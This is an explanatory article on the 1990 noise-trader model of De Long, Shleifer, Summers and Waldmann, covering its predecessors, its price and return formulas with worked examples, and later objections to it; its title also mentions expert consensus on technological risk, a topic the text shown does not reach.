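# The Noise-Trader Model: Why Mispricing Can Outlast Arbitrage, and Whether Expert Consensus on Technological Risk Can Go Wrong the Same Way

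## The argument that arbitrage keeps prices right

The noise-trader model is a theory in financial economics that explains how investors with mistaken beliefs can hold an asset's price away from what the asset is worth, even while better-informed investors bet against them. J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann set it out in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). They challenged an argument that most financial economists of the time took for granted, that a wrong price will not stay wrong for long because somebody can make money by correcting it. The economist Robin Hanson uses noise traders to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the model's, arguing that their presence makes betting markets more accurate.

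### What an arbitrageur does

The fundamental value of an asset is the value of its future payments, correctly discounted for delay and risk. Summers (1986) treats a security as a sequence of cash flows, which are dividends for a share and coupons for a bond, plus a final liquidation payment if the security has an end. A mispricing is a gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value.

If anyone can borrow or save at 10 percent, a security that will certainly pay $110 a year from now and nothing afterwards is worth $100 today, because $100 in the bank would also grow to $110. If the security sells for $90, a trader can borrow $90, buy it, collect $110 at the end of the year, repay $99 and keep $11, without putting up any money. If it sells for $120, she can sell it short. She borrows the security from an owner, sells it for $120 and saves the money at 10 percent. A year later she has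 $132, pays the owner the $110 he would have received from the security, and keeps $22.

Arbitrage is buying an asset when its price is too low, or selling it when its price is too high, to profit when the price corrects. These trades also help correct the price. If a share is worth $100, an arbitrageur's buying pushes a $90 price up and her selling pushes a $120 price down, and the profit runs out only when the price reaches $100.

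Ordinary shares have no date on which they pay a known sum. Without such a date, the trader who sold short at $120 makes money only if the price falls while she can still hold her position. If the price rises to $140 next month and the owner wants his security back, she has to pay $140 for something she sold at $120, and she loses $20 even though she was right about the value. Her horizon is how long she can hold the position before she must close it or somebody judges her on the result.

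### Friedman and Fama

Milton Friedman made his version of the argument about currencies in his 1953 essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates." *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969* (Tavlas, 2023) ranks it among the most influential articles on the subject in the Bretton Woods years, when governments held exchange rates fixed. A common objection to letting currencies float was that speculators would make exchange rates unstable. Friedman answered that speculators who habitually did this would lose money, because pushing a price further from its usual level means buying when it is already high or selling when it is already low.

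He allowed that professionals might do well while "a changing body of amateurs regularly lost larger sums"; he merely thought the presumption was against it. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because if new amateurs keep arriving, bad judgment stays in the market even after the old ones are ruined.

Eugene Fama made the argument about shares in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (1965). He granted that mistaken opinion can be contagious. Someone who thinks a share is too cheap attracts others who agree and persuades some who don't, and the price can then rise well above "intrinsic value", his term for fundamental value. But traders who are good at estimating that value will expect the price to fall back, and will sell the share or sell it short. If there are enough of these traders, the bubble may never start. Fama could not say how many would be enough, but he thought their resources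 mattered more than their number, and that one well-informed and well-funded specialist per security might be sufficient.

The argument combines two claims. The first, price correction, is that informed traders push prices back to fundamental value. The second, market selection, is that people who misjudge value lose their money and so stop affecting prices. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987), an earlier version of the 1990 paper, credited price correction to Fama and market selection to Friedman. The published version credited both men with both claims.

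Either claim could be true without the other. Noise traders might keep their money forever without distorting prices, if arbitrageurs always offset their trades. It is also possible that noise traders eventually go broke but prices are badly wrong until they do. Much of the argument's strength comes from combining the two claims, because if arbitrage corrects prices only partly, noise traders' losses will eventually drive them out of the market and remove the remaining error.

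Both arguments rest on assumptions that neither man defended at length. Fama assumed that sophisticated traders expect prices to move "eventually" toward intrinsic value, but a trader who is short at $120 needs to know when. Friedman assumed that destabilising a price is much the same as losing money. Economists had found counterexamples to this in the 1950s and 1960s, well before the noise-trader paper, but these relied on either a handful of speculators with market power or irrational behaviour by everyone else. *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (Hart and Kreps, 1986) gave a counterexample that required neither condition.

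Their example is a storable commodity that normally sells for $10. In one period out of a hundred, demand is enormous and the price is $1,000. A warning sign always appears the period before, but nine times out of ten it is a false alarm. Speculators who see the sign buy 50 units and store them, even though two-fifths will spoil, because a one-in-ten chance of selling at $1,000 more than makes up for the likely loss. Usually the surge in demand doesn't come. If no new warning has appeared, they sell the 30 units that survive, and the price drops to $9. It never fell that low before speculators entered the market, and now it does about 8 percent of the time. These speculators are rational and make money on average, but they make the price less stable because they buy when a price rise becomes more likely, not when the price is low.

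Hart and Kreps admitted that their example was contrived, and claimed only that speculation can destabilise prices. Jeremy Stein showed in 1987 that new speculators can also make a price less informative to the people already trading. Everyone in both models is rational and nobody is wrong about value, so neither is a theory of mispricing. But Friedman's argument relied on speculators losing money when they destabilise a market, and both results show that they need not.

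### Prices that are right and prices that are hard to beat

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect available information, so nobody can systematically beat the market without taking extra risk. It combines two ideas. The first is that prices are as accurate as anyone could make them with what is known. In 1965, Fama defined an efficient market this way, as one whose prices are at every moment the best estimates of intrinsic value. The second is that the market is hard to beat. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the subject connects the two in the usual way: analysts look for mispriced shares, and their trading moves prices to the present value of future cash flows, which leaves no abnormal profit after allowing for risk.

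If prices are right, investors will find it hard to beat the market, but their difficulty doesn't prove that prices are right. Suppose a security worth $100 trades at $120 and may well rise to $140 before falling back. It is mispriced, but a short seller who might have to close her position next month can't safely profit from it.

Most of Fama's own evidence was about whether investors could beat the market. He studied daily prices for the thirty shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, with between about 1,200 and 1,700 days for each, and concluded that past price changes were of no real use for predicting later ones. He also looked at thirty-nine mutual funds over the 1950s. Their investors earned 14.1 percent a year after sales charges, against 14.7 percent for the market as a whole. Before sales charges, the funds earned 14.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the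 market. No fund ranked among the top twenty in every year, and Fama wrote that the sophisticated analyst had not yet been detected.

It is odd that sophisticated analysts earn no excess returns if, as the theory holds, they are the ones who correct prices. Fama could reply that they have done this so well that no excess returns remain to be earned. But they would also earn none if prices were often wrong and nobody could tell when they would recover. Share returns vary so much from year to year that it is very hard to distinguish the two situations with a test, a problem Summers stressed in 1986.

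Later defenders have tended to fall back on the weaker reading. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, held that there are no $100 bills lying around for professionals or amateurs to pick up. He conceded that markets have made "egregious mistakes", including the internet bubble, but insisted that true value wins out in the end. This weaker kind of efficiency is probably enough for a saver choosing an index fund. But the price has to be right for someone who wants to read a forecast off it, and for the ideal that Fama (1970) described in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a market whose prices are accurate signals for allocating resources.

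### Noise traders

A noise trader trades on a belief or signal that carries no information about value. The term goes back to Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), which models a market with one insider who knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. Kyle needed noise traders to hide the insider's orders from the market makers, who see only the total of all orders. Without noise traders, the market makers would know that every order came from the insider and would move the price against him at once.

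In the simplest version, with one round of trading, the insider's order is x = β(v − p₀), where v is the true value and p₀ is what the market makers expected it to be. They then set the price at p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where u is the random order from noise traders. Kyle solved for the two constants:

β = σᵤ / σᵥ and λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

Here σᵤ measures how widely noise orders vary, and σᵥ measures how uncertain the value is. If σᵤ doubles, β doubles and λ halves. The insider trades twice as much and his expected profit doubles, at the noise traders' expense. But an order of a given size moves the price half as far, and the price remains exactly as informative as before. On average it moves half the distance from p₀ to v, however much noise there is. This result assumes that the insider is risk neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average profit. Kyle remarked in passing that it would disappear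 if the insider disliked risk.

Black (1986), in *Noise*, described noise traders as people who trade "on noise as if it were information", or who perhaps simply enjoy trading. He thought markets could hardly exist without them. Without noise traders, someone with real information about a company would expect only another informed person to take the other side, and would know that one of them must be mistaken. If the mistaken one declines, there is no trade. Noise traders are willing to take the other side, and as a group they usually lose money.

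So far this is compatible with Friedman, but Black did not think informed traders would remove all the noise from prices. Their information does not guarantee a profit, and a larger position carries more risk. They also cannot be sure whether the price already reflects what they know. If it does, they are trading on noise themselves. Pricing errors therefore accumulate, and prices may return toward value too gradually for anyone to notice. Black proposed calling a market efficient if the price is within a factor of two of value, though he admitted that the factor was arbitrary. He guessed that almost all markets meet this test at least 90 percent of the time. By that standard, the $100 security is efficiently priced at $51 and at $199. *Black was right*, by Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues, later found typical errors close to Black's factor of two, which lasted for years.

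Black thought that more noise trading makes prices less accurate even though it attracts more informed trading, but he noted that in Kyle's models it can make them more accurate. The difference lies largely in how much risk informed traders are willing to take. Hanson's case for betting markets is closer to Kyle's view.

### An older doubt

John Maynard Keynes described the informed trader's predicament in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* in 1936. He wrote that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. Professionals therefore use their skill to predict how the crowd will value investments. He compared them to entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, where the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice,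 so each entrant has to guess what the others will guess.

Keynes doubted that a patient investor who ignored the crowd would make large profits in the long run. Such an investor needs larger reserves, cannot safely borrow much, and runs greater risks than one who guesses the crowd's behavior well. If he manages money for a committee or a board, its members will think him rash when he succeeds and show him little mercy when he fails. Keynes concluded that someone who cares about his reputation does better "to fail conventionally" than to succeed by going against the crowd.

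Keynes was an experienced investor, but he offered no model and little evidence for these observations. An economist who agreed with Friedman could accept them all and still expect the patient investors, however few, to end up with the money.

### The 1990 paper

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann set out to show that this expectation can fail. A late draft of their paper, *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), dates the first draft to December 1986. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated a prepublication version in October 1987. It opened with Friedman's passage, then Keynes's, then an anonymous line: "If you're so rich, why aren't you smart?" The final paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in August 1990, kept only the Keynes quotation.

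De Long and colleagues challenged both the correction and the selection arguments. Others had already shown that arbitrageurs hold back when an asset's payments are uncertain, and that noise traders may then take a very long time to lose their money. De Long and colleagues added a risk that remains even when the payments are certain. They called it noise trader risk, the risk that noise traders' opinions become more extreme before the arbitrageur has to close her position, as when the price rises from $120 to $140. Arbitrageurs who dislike risk and have short horizons will therefore bet too little to bring the price all the way back.

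They answered the argument that selection removes noise traders from the market by showing that the same risk can give noise traders higher average returns. The risk deters cautious investors from buying the asset, which lowers its price and raises the return to those who still hold it. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of it than anyone else. Whether higher average returns also let them survive in the long run is a separate question.

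## How the 1990 model sets a price

Gabaix (2004), in *14.127 Behavioral Economics. Lecture 11*, led his students up to the 1990 model through a simpler one, in which arbitrageurs hold back only because an asset's payments are uncertain. A share pays one uncertain dividend, with average D and variance v, and then nothing. Irrational investors buy q of the Q shares, and rational investors hold the rest if the price is low enough to make the risk worth taking. If a measures how much they dislike risk, the price is

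p = (D − av(Q − q)) / (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate. The more shares irrational investors buy, the less risk remains for everyone else and the higher the price goes. But if the dividend is certain, v is zero and q drops out of the formula. The price is then D/(1 + r), however wildly the irrational investors trade.

To isolate noise trader risk, De Long and colleagues gave their mispriced asset a dividend that never varies, and let every investor know it.

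### Two assets and two kinds of investor

The model has two assets, and both pay the same dividend r in every period, forever. Anyone can turn a unit of goods into a unit of the safe asset, or turn it back, at any time, so its price is always 1 and r is the riskless interest rate. The supply of the unsafe asset is fixed at one unit. Its fundamental value is also 1, because an endless dividend of r discounted at the rate r is worth r/r. De Long and colleagues usually think of the unsafe asset as the whole stock market and the safe one as a short-term bond.

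Investors live for two periods. When young, they receive an income and invest all of it, deciding only how to divide it between the two assets. When old, they collect their dividends, sell the unsafe asset to the next generation, and spend everything. Economists call this an overlapping generations model, and it goes back to a 1958 paper by Paul Samuelson. Its main effect here is that whoever buys the unsafe asset must sell it one period later, at whatever price the next generation will pay.

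A share μ of each generation are noise traders, and the rest are sophisticated investors. Noise traders misjudge the average price next period by ρ, so if the correct average is 0.85 and ρ is 0.02, they expect 0.87. All noise traders in a generation make the same error, and each generation's error is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean ρ* and variance s². If ρ* is positive, noise traders are bullish on average.

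Apart from their error of ρ, noise traders are right about everything, including how much the price is likely to vary. This assumption is a little odd, since someone who is always off by exactly ρ must in some sense have worked out the correct answer first. De Long and colleagues said in a footnote that they made the assumption for simplicity, and reported that a more complicated version, based on noise traders' expectations of the price itself, gave much the same results.

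The model also assumes, for convenience, that noise traders' errors are normally distributed and drawn afresh each period. *Noise Traders Incarnate* estimated real noise trading from a retail broker's records, small trades on US exchanges and flows into retail mutual funds, and found that independent, normally distributed noise described it well only at a monthly frequency. A period in the 1990 model is closer to a year than to a day, so the assumption may be roughly right, though errors that persist from one period to the next would make arbitrage harder.

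Sophisticated investors know the noise traders' current error and the distribution from which the next one will come, but not the next error itself.

Both groups dislike risk in the same way. Their utility is U = −e^(−2γw), where w is their wealth when old and γ measures risk aversion. When w is normally distributed, an investor who maximises the average of U also maximises

(average of w) − γ × (variance of w)

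Each investor will therefore give up the same amount of expected wealth to avoid each unit of variance, however rich he is. The exponent contains 2γ, so γ is half the coefficient of risk aversion that economists normally quote.

### From beliefs to a price

Let p be the price of the unsafe asset today, m the true average of next period's price, and V its variance. Someone who buys a unit of the unsafe asset gets r + m next period, on average. The same money in the safe asset would have grown to (1 + r)p. If a sophisticated investor buys x units, her average gain rises in proportion to x, but the variance of her wealth rises with x². She therefore chooses x to maximise

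x(r + m − (1 + r)p) − γx²V

and she stops buying when the gain from a little more no longer makes up for the added risk, at

x = (r + m − (1 + r)p) / (2γV)

A noise trader does the same calculation with m + ρ in place of m:

x = (r + m + ρ − (1 + r)p) / (2γV)

Either demand can be negative, which means selling short. The two demands differ by ρ/(2γV), so a given disagreement produces bigger bets when the price is more predictable. If V were zero, each side would be certain the other was wrong and would try to bet an infinite amount. Uncertainty about the price keeps every bet finite, including those that would otherwise have corrected the price.

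The old sell everything they own, so the young must hold exactly one unit between them. Adding up the two demands in the proportions 1 − μ and μ, and setting the total equal to 1, gives

p = (r + m + μρ − 2γV) / (1 + r)

This formula still contains m and V, which are facts about next period's price. De Long and colleagues look for a steady state, in which the price has the same distribution in every period. The average of p must then be m, and the average of ρ is ρ*. Taking averages on both sides and solving for m gives

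m = 1 + μρ*/r − 2γV/r

From one generation to the next, only ρ changes. It enters the price as μρ/(1 + r), so the variance of the price is

V = μ²s²/(1 + r)²

Putting m and V back into the formula for p produces the model's central result, which Gabaix also derives:

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²s²/(r(1 + r)²)

### What pulls the price away from 1

Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent (r = 0.10) and half of all investors are noise traders (μ = 0.5). The noise traders overestimate next period's price by 0.02 on average (ρ* = 0.02), and the standard deviation of their error is also 0.02 (s = 0.02). Let γ be 150.

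The formula starts from the fundamental value of 1. The next term, μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r), is the effect of today's mood. It is zero when noise traders are as bullish as usual, and it makes the price vary with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The effect is small because a mood lasts only one period, so everyone who buys today expects to sell to a generation in an average mood.

The term μρ*/r, which De Long and colleagues call price pressure, adds 0.10 to the price. This is the effect of a lasting average bullishness of 0.02, and it is eleven times the 0.009 added when one generation is 0.02 more bullish than usual. Lasting bullishness has a larger effect because today's buyers will sell to people who are also likely to be bullish, and who will pay more for the same reason. De Long and colleagues explain price pressure in terms of risk. Bullish noise traders hold more than their share of the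 asset, which leaves less risk for sophisticated investors, who therefore accept a lower return.

The last part is the discount for noise trader risk, 2γμ²s²/(r(1 + r)²), which lowers the price by about 0.248. The average price is therefore about 0.852. Every investor knows that the asset pays exactly what the safe asset pays, yet it sells for 15 percent less.

De Long and colleagues call this discount "the heart of the model". A sophisticated investor who buys at 0.852 earns a dividend yield of 11.7 percent instead of 10. She would like to buy a lot at that price, but she has to sell next period, when noise traders may be more pessimistic. In an average period she holds about 0.60 units and each noise trader holds about 1.40. Both think the asset is cheap, but neither will buy more because the extra risk would outweigh the extra return.

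The dividends carry no risk, so the economy as a whole bears none. Investors demand compensation only because other investors' opinions are unpredictable, which is what De Long and colleagues mean when they write that noise traders "create their own space". Even in a generation with ρ = 0, when noise traders judge the price correctly and hold the same portfolio as everyone else, the discount remains and the price is only about 0.843, because the next generation of noise traders may misjudge it.

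The discount grows with the square of the noise traders' share, μ, while price pressure grows in proportion to μ. If μ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, price pressure drops to 0.05 and the discount to 0.062, and the average price rises to 0.988.

### How much risk aversion the example needs

A γ of 150 is very high. Suppose an investor has $100,000, and let that equal one unit of wealth in the model, roughly enough to buy her share of the unsafe asset. With γ = 150, she would pay about $770 to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose $1,000. With γ = 5, which is at the cautious end of what economists usually assume, she would pay about $50.

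The discount shrinks in proportion to γ, and price pressure doesn't change at all:

| γ | Discount for noise trader risk | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.248 | 0.852 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.935 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 1.017 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 1.083 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.092 |

At the bottom of the table the asset is still mispriced, but its price is now too high. Arbitrageurs are bolder and bet more, but they don't bring the price back to 1 because noise traders have the same γ and become bolder too. With γ = 5, the average noise trader borrows to hold about 13 units and the average sophisticated investor is short about 11, though only one unit exists per person. Lenders probably wouldn't let them borrow that much.

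Bigger swings in opinion can also produce a large discount, since the formula depends on γ multiplied by s². With γ = 5 and s = 0.11, the discount is 0.25 and the price has a standard deviation of 0.05. Real stock markets move more than that in an ordinary year, so the size of the discount alone is not a good reason to dismiss the model. But bigger swings also reduce what noise traders earn, which affects whether they can do better than sophisticated investors.

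Noise traders need not be half of all investors to affect the price as much as they do with μ = 0.5. Many real investors buy an index fund and leave it alone, neither trading on noise nor betting against it. De Long and colleagues pointed out in 1987 that if most investors are passive in this way, a small group of noise traders can move the price a long way, because so few people are willing to take the other side. Suppose 80 percent of investors always hold one unit each, 10 percent are noise traders and 10 percent are sophisticated. The price is then exactly what it was with μ = 0.5, because the effect of noise traders depends on their number relative to the number of people prepared to bet against them.

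Mendel and Shleifer (2012), in *Chasing Noise*, found another way for a few noise traders to have a large effect. Some rational investors in their model have no information of their own and occasionally mistake noise for information. They then trade in the same direction as the noise traders, adding to an error they would correct if they recognised it.

### Why the errors have to be shared

The model assumes that every noise trader in a generation makes the same mistake. If each drew his own ρ, the differences would largely cancel out across a large group. The average error would stay close to ρ*, the price would hardly move, and noise trader risk would disappear. De Long and colleagues suggest that noise traders get their false signals from technical analysts, stockbrokers and economic consultants, who each advise many people, so shared mistakes are at least plausible.

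*Is Noise Trading Cancelled Out by Aggregation?* disputes the general idea that independent errors don't matter. They can affect the price if an investor's demand isn't a straight-line function of his error. If short selling is impossible, for example, an extreme optimist can buy a lot, while an extreme pessimist can only sell what he has. Errors can also matter through wealth. When a share goes up, the optimists who own it get richer, and their extra buying can push it up further. Neither effect operates in the 1990 model, where demand is a straight-line function of ρ and investors spend all their wealth before they die, so only a common error can affect the price.

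The errors also have to affect the market as a whole. Suppose the unsafe asset consisted of a hundred small, equally risky ones, and noise traders' errors about each were unrelated to their errors about the others. An arbitrageur who spread her money evenly over all of them would face a hundredth of the variance she would face if she put the same total into one. The discount of 0.248 would fall to about 0.0025. Prices of individual assets would also respond little to noise, provided noise traders' bets on each were small compared with what all the diversified arbitrageurs could absorb.

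This is why De Long and colleagues apply the model to the stock market rather than to a single company. A fashion for one firm's shares doesn't create noise trader risk of this kind unless it tends to rise and fall with fashions for other assets. They acknowledge that fashions for single firms could matter if trading costs limited each arbitrageur to a few stocks, but they don't model this.

### Lifetimes and final payments

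An investor who lived forever could remove the discount. She could borrow 0.852 to buy a unit, pay 0.085 in interest each period out of a dividend of 0.10, and keep the difference without ever having to sell. The discount persists because investors in the model must sell after one period, and it shrinks if they can hold for longer.

The model also requires that the asset never make a certain final payment. Suppose the asset is certain to pay 1 + r next period and then cease to exist. Sophisticated investors would want to trade an infinite amount at any price other than 1. Noise traders, if they still misjudged the payment by ρ, would want to do the same at any price other than 1 + ρ/(1 + r). No price satisfies both groups, so a certain final payment leaves the model without an equilibrium rather than bringing the price to 1. In a real market, the outcome would probably depend on which side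 ran out of money or credit first, but the basic model limits neither.

Uncertain dividends solve this problem. If the dividend has variance d, and its surprises are unrelated to noise traders' moods, the risk of holding the asset for one period is V + d instead of V. Nobody is ever sure of the return, so the model works even with a known final date. In the version that goes on forever, the average price becomes

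m = 1 + μρ*/r − 2γ(V + d)/r

If γ = 5 and s = 0.11, as before, and the dividend of 0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.02, dividend risk alone would lower the price by 0.04. The asset's fundamental value, which allows for that risk, is now 0.96. Noise trader risk lowers the price by another 0.25.

### Negative prices and unlimited borrowing

Because noise traders' opinion is normally distributed, their pessimism has no limit, and the price can fall below zero. In the worked example, raising the standard deviation of opinion from 0.02 to 0.05 lowers the average price to about −0.45. Investors would then be paying to get rid of an asset that always pays 0.10 a period.

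Gabaix noted this problem in his lecture, along with a deeper one. Suppose the price can never be negative, as with a real share. Then it can't be below 0.091 either, because a buyer at that price would collect a dividend of 0.10, as much as the safe asset would pay, even if the unsafe asset then became worthless. A buyer is therefore sure of at least 0.191 next period, so the price can't be below 0.174. Repeating the step raises the minimum price to 1.

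De Long and colleagues knew about this. In an appendix to the 1987 version, they showed that any upper limit on the price brings it down to 1 in the same way. A price fixed at 1 is not an equilibrium either, because noise traders who are certain that it will rise want to buy an infinite amount. The basic model therefore works only if the price has no limits. In the worked example, the price would have to fall 94 standard deviations below its average to reach zero, but the equilibrium depends on this being possible.

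In one proposed repair to the model, the government confiscates the asset with a very small probability each period. Sophisticated investors refuse to risk falling below a subsistence level of consumption, so they spend on the asset only what they can afford to lose. Noise traders switch at random between optimism and pessimism. As the chance of confiscation approaches zero, the asset's fundamental value approaches 1. But if each sophisticated investor can spare only 0.7 and r is 0.10, the price still moves between about 0.70 and 0.75. If each can spare 1 or more, the price stays close to 1.

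De Long and colleagues called this example contrived, and it does change the explanation. Noise traders still cause every price movement, but sophisticated investors hold back because they fear confiscation and have too little money to spare, neither of which depends on the next generation's mood.

Mark Loewenstein and Gregory Willard pressed the objection further in *The Limits of Investor Behavior* (2006). They traced the mispricing partly to the safe asset, which investors in the model can create or cash in without limit. If noise traders are bullish enough, the young pay the old more than their whole income for the unsafe asset. They have to borrow the difference, but nobody in this economy has it to lend. An account from their university, *Limits of Investor behavior* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007), calls this an unstated assumption of unlimited borrowing. Loewenstein and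 Willard showed that if prices cannot be negative and investors cannot withdraw safe assets without limit, two assets with the same payments must have the same price.

This is a serious objection to the claim that opinion can keep a price wrong without any other risk or constraint. It matters less for the idea that unpredictable opinion adds to the risks arbitrageurs already face, since real shares have uncertain dividends and real arbitrageurs run out of money.

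The model's price may not be the only possible one. Suppose noise traders buy a random quantity each period, whatever the price. If sophisticated investors are sure that the price will always be 1, they face no risk, so they take the other side of any trade at 1 and the price stays there. If they expect the price to move, they demand compensation for the risk, and it does move. De Long and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that both equilibria are possible. Bhushan, Brown and Mello (1997), in *Do Noise Traders “Create Their Own Space?”*, found that a single noisy equilibrium exists only under strong assumptions. Noise traders must be right about volatility, wrong about average returns, and able to take infinite positions. Otherwise there can be several noisy equilibria alongside the one in which the price is always right, with conflicting predictions about what happens when conditions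 change. Bhushan and colleagues also found that short horizons are neither necessary nor sufficient for noise to affect prices. For example, the price of a long-lived asset with risky payments can be noisy even when investors look far ahead.

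## Why noise traders can earn more than rational investors

In the 1990 model, noise traders buy high and sell low, as Friedman argued. They buy most when other noise traders are buying, and they usually sell to a generation that is less bullish. But if they are bullish on average, they also hold more than their share of the risky asset, which yields 11.7 percent when the safe asset yields 10. They earn more than rational investors if the extra return from these holdings exceeds what they lose through bad timing.

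### The return gap

Everyone earns r on the safe asset, so two investors with the same income can end up with different amounts only if they hold different quantities of the unsafe one. De Long and colleagues therefore calculate the gap by multiplying the difference in holdings by how much more a unit of the unsafe asset earns than the same money would have earned in the safe asset.

In a generation whose error is ρ, each noise trader holds ρ/(2γV) more units than each sophisticated investor. The price formula gives the average extra earnings per unit:

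r + m − (1 + r)p = 2γV − μρ

The first part, 2γV, is the reward for bearing noise trader risk. Noise traders lose μρ of it because their own buying raises the price. Multiplying the extra units by the extra earnings gives the expected gap for that generation:

ρ − μρ²/(2γV)

To average over generations, replace ρ with ρ* and ρ² with its average, which is ρ*² + s². Since V is μ²s²/(1 + r)², the result is

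average gap = ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + s²) / (2γμs²)

With the numbers used so far (r = 0.10, μ = 0.5, ρ* = 0.02, s = 0.02 and γ = 150), the average noise trader earns about 0.0039 units of wealth more per period than the average sophisticated investor, or about $390 if one unit is $100,000.

### Four effects

De Long and colleagues find four effects in this formula. The first term, ρ*, is the "hold more" effect. In the example, noise traders hold on average 0.81 units more than sophisticated investors. If their bullishness did not affect the price, each unit would earn an extra 0.0248, and noise traders would be ahead by 0.020.

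But their bullishness raises the price, which reduces the extra earnings per unit to 0.0148. This price pressure effect, the ρ*² in the formula, costs them about 0.008.

Bad timing, which De Long and colleagues call the Friedman effect, costs noise traders another 0.008 and is represented by the s² in the numerator. Suppose their error is 0.04 in half of all generations and zero in the other half, which gives the same average and variance as in the example. When the error is 0.04, they hold 1.61 extra units, but the price is so high that each unit earns only 0.0048 more than the safe asset. When the error is zero, each unit earns 0.0248 more, but they hold no more units than rational investors do. They therefore earn 0.0077 more than rational investors in the first case and the same amount in the second, for an average advantage of 0.0039.

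The fourth effect, "create space", comes from the denominator, 2γμs². When the risk is greater or investors dislike it more, sophisticated investors bet less against noise traders' mistakes, and both losses shrink. If γ doubles to 300, each loss halves and the gap rises to about 0.012.

If swings in opinion (s) grow while risk aversion (γ) stays the same, noise traders lose no more from bad timing than before, because each unit of disagreement now produces smaller bets. They also lose less from price pressure, so their returns improve relative to those of sophisticated investors. They do much worse if s rises while γ falls. With γ = 5 and s = 0.11, the discount for noise trader risk is still 0.25, but noise traders earn about 0.23 less per period than sophisticated investors. Both groups are now willing to make large bets, and noise traders are usually on the wrong side.

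### Only moderate optimists come out ahead

The table shows how the gap changes with noise traders' average bullishness. The figures are rounded.

| Average bullishness (ρ*) | Holding more | Price pressure | Bad timing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.0200 | −0.0081 | −0.0081 | −0.0361 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0081 | −0.0081 |
| 0.02 | 0.0200 | −0.0081 | −0.0081 | 0.0039 |
| 0.03 | 0.0300 | −0.0182 | −0.0081 | 0.0038 |
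| 0.05 | 0.0500 | −0.0504 | −0.0081 | −0.0085 |

Noise traders who are right on average still earn less than sophisticated investors, because their timing is bad and they don't compensate by holding more of the asset. Pessimistic noise traders do worse, since they leave most of the reward for risk to the people betting against them. Very bullish noise traders push the price up until little reward is left. In this example, noise traders earn more than sophisticated investors only if their average bullishness, ρ*, is between about 0.010 and 0.039, and then by at most about 0.0043.

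The share of noise traders also matters. If they are a quarter of investors instead of half, prices vary less, sophisticated investors bet against them more heavily, and the gap falls to about −0.012. Noise traders must be at least 40 percent of investors to earn more than sophisticated investors. Passive investors who always hold one unit don't count toward the investor total, for the same reason that they don't affect the price.

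De Long and colleagues acknowledged in 1987 that noise traders do well only if they are bullish, but not too bullish. They thought this was enough for their argument, because any population probably contains several kinds of noise traders, and economists can't ignore them all if some prosper. This is a fair answer to the claim that people who misjudge prices must lose money, but it doesn't show that the successful kind is common.

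Friedman's argument treats sophisticated investors' demand as fixed, but in the model that demand falls when noise traders enter the market. The paper explains this difference in a footnote.

### Why the higher return is a bad deal

A sophisticated investor could copy the noise traders' holdings and earn the same average return. She chooses not to because of the risk, and by the model's standard she is right. Noise traders dislike risk as much as she does, and take more of it only because they misjudge the return they will earn for it.

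De Long and colleagues calculate how much of the safe asset someone would have to give the average noise trader to make him as well off as a sophisticated investor:

(1 + r)²(1 + ρ*²/s²) / (4γμ²)

In the example, this is about 0.016 per period, or $1,600 for someone with $100,000. The extra risk is as bad for him as losing $2,000, and his higher average return makes up for only $390 of that.

Noise traders who are too pessimistic by 0.02 on average need the same compensation as those who are too optimistic by 0.02, even though the pessimists earn far less. This is because an investor's welfare loss depends on how far their holdings are from the best choice, in either direction. More erratic opinions reduce the compensation needed, because greater risk discourages noise traders, like everyone else, from making large bets.

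Sophisticated investors are better off with noise traders in the market than without them. They can still put everything in the safe asset, and they can also buy an asset that pays more on average. In the example, this opportunity is worth about 0.006 per period to each of them. De Long and colleagues note in a footnote that this result requires the supply of the unsafe asset to be fixed. If it isn't, noise traders can make capital riskier while reducing the reward for bearing risk, and sophisticated investors can end up worse off.

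The welfare result also depends on each investor being too small to affect the price. *Noise Trading in Small Markets* (Palomino, 1994) studies a version with a limited number of traders, each of whom knows that his own orders move the price. Rational traders then bet less against noise traders, because their own large orders would worsen the price they get. This increases the noise traders' lead in average returns. Everyone also trades smaller quantities, so the difference in risk between the two groups shrinks. Moderately bullish noise traders can then be better off than rational traders even after allowing for risk, because their mistakes hurt the rational traders more than themselves.

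Palomino was thinking of shares in small companies, and thought the result might matter for the typical share on a European exchange. But the market may have to be very small for the result to hold. With the numbers used above, his formula still leaves noise traders worse off than rational investors in a market with two of each. The result would also hold in larger markets if noise traders' errors were smaller relative to the reward for risk.

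### Where the extra return comes from

Noise traders and rational investors both earn more than the safe rate on average. This seems impossible, because noise traders produce nothing and their presence changes neither the dividend nor anyone's income.

De Long and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why noise traders can earn more than rational investors. At first there are no noise traders, and the unsafe asset sells for 1. Then an unexpected announcement says that the next generation will include some. In the worked example, the price immediately drops to about 0.843, its level in any generation with ρ = 0. The people who already own the asset lose 0.157 per unit.

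Every later generation gains from this. The average price is 0.852, so each generation pays about 0.148 less for the asset than it would without noise traders. It invests the difference in the safe asset at 10 percent and earns 0.0148 per period. The first buyers gain slightly more because bullish noise traders are not yet supporting the price they pay. Discounted at 10 percent, the expected gains of all later generations add up to 0.157, exactly what the original owners lost.

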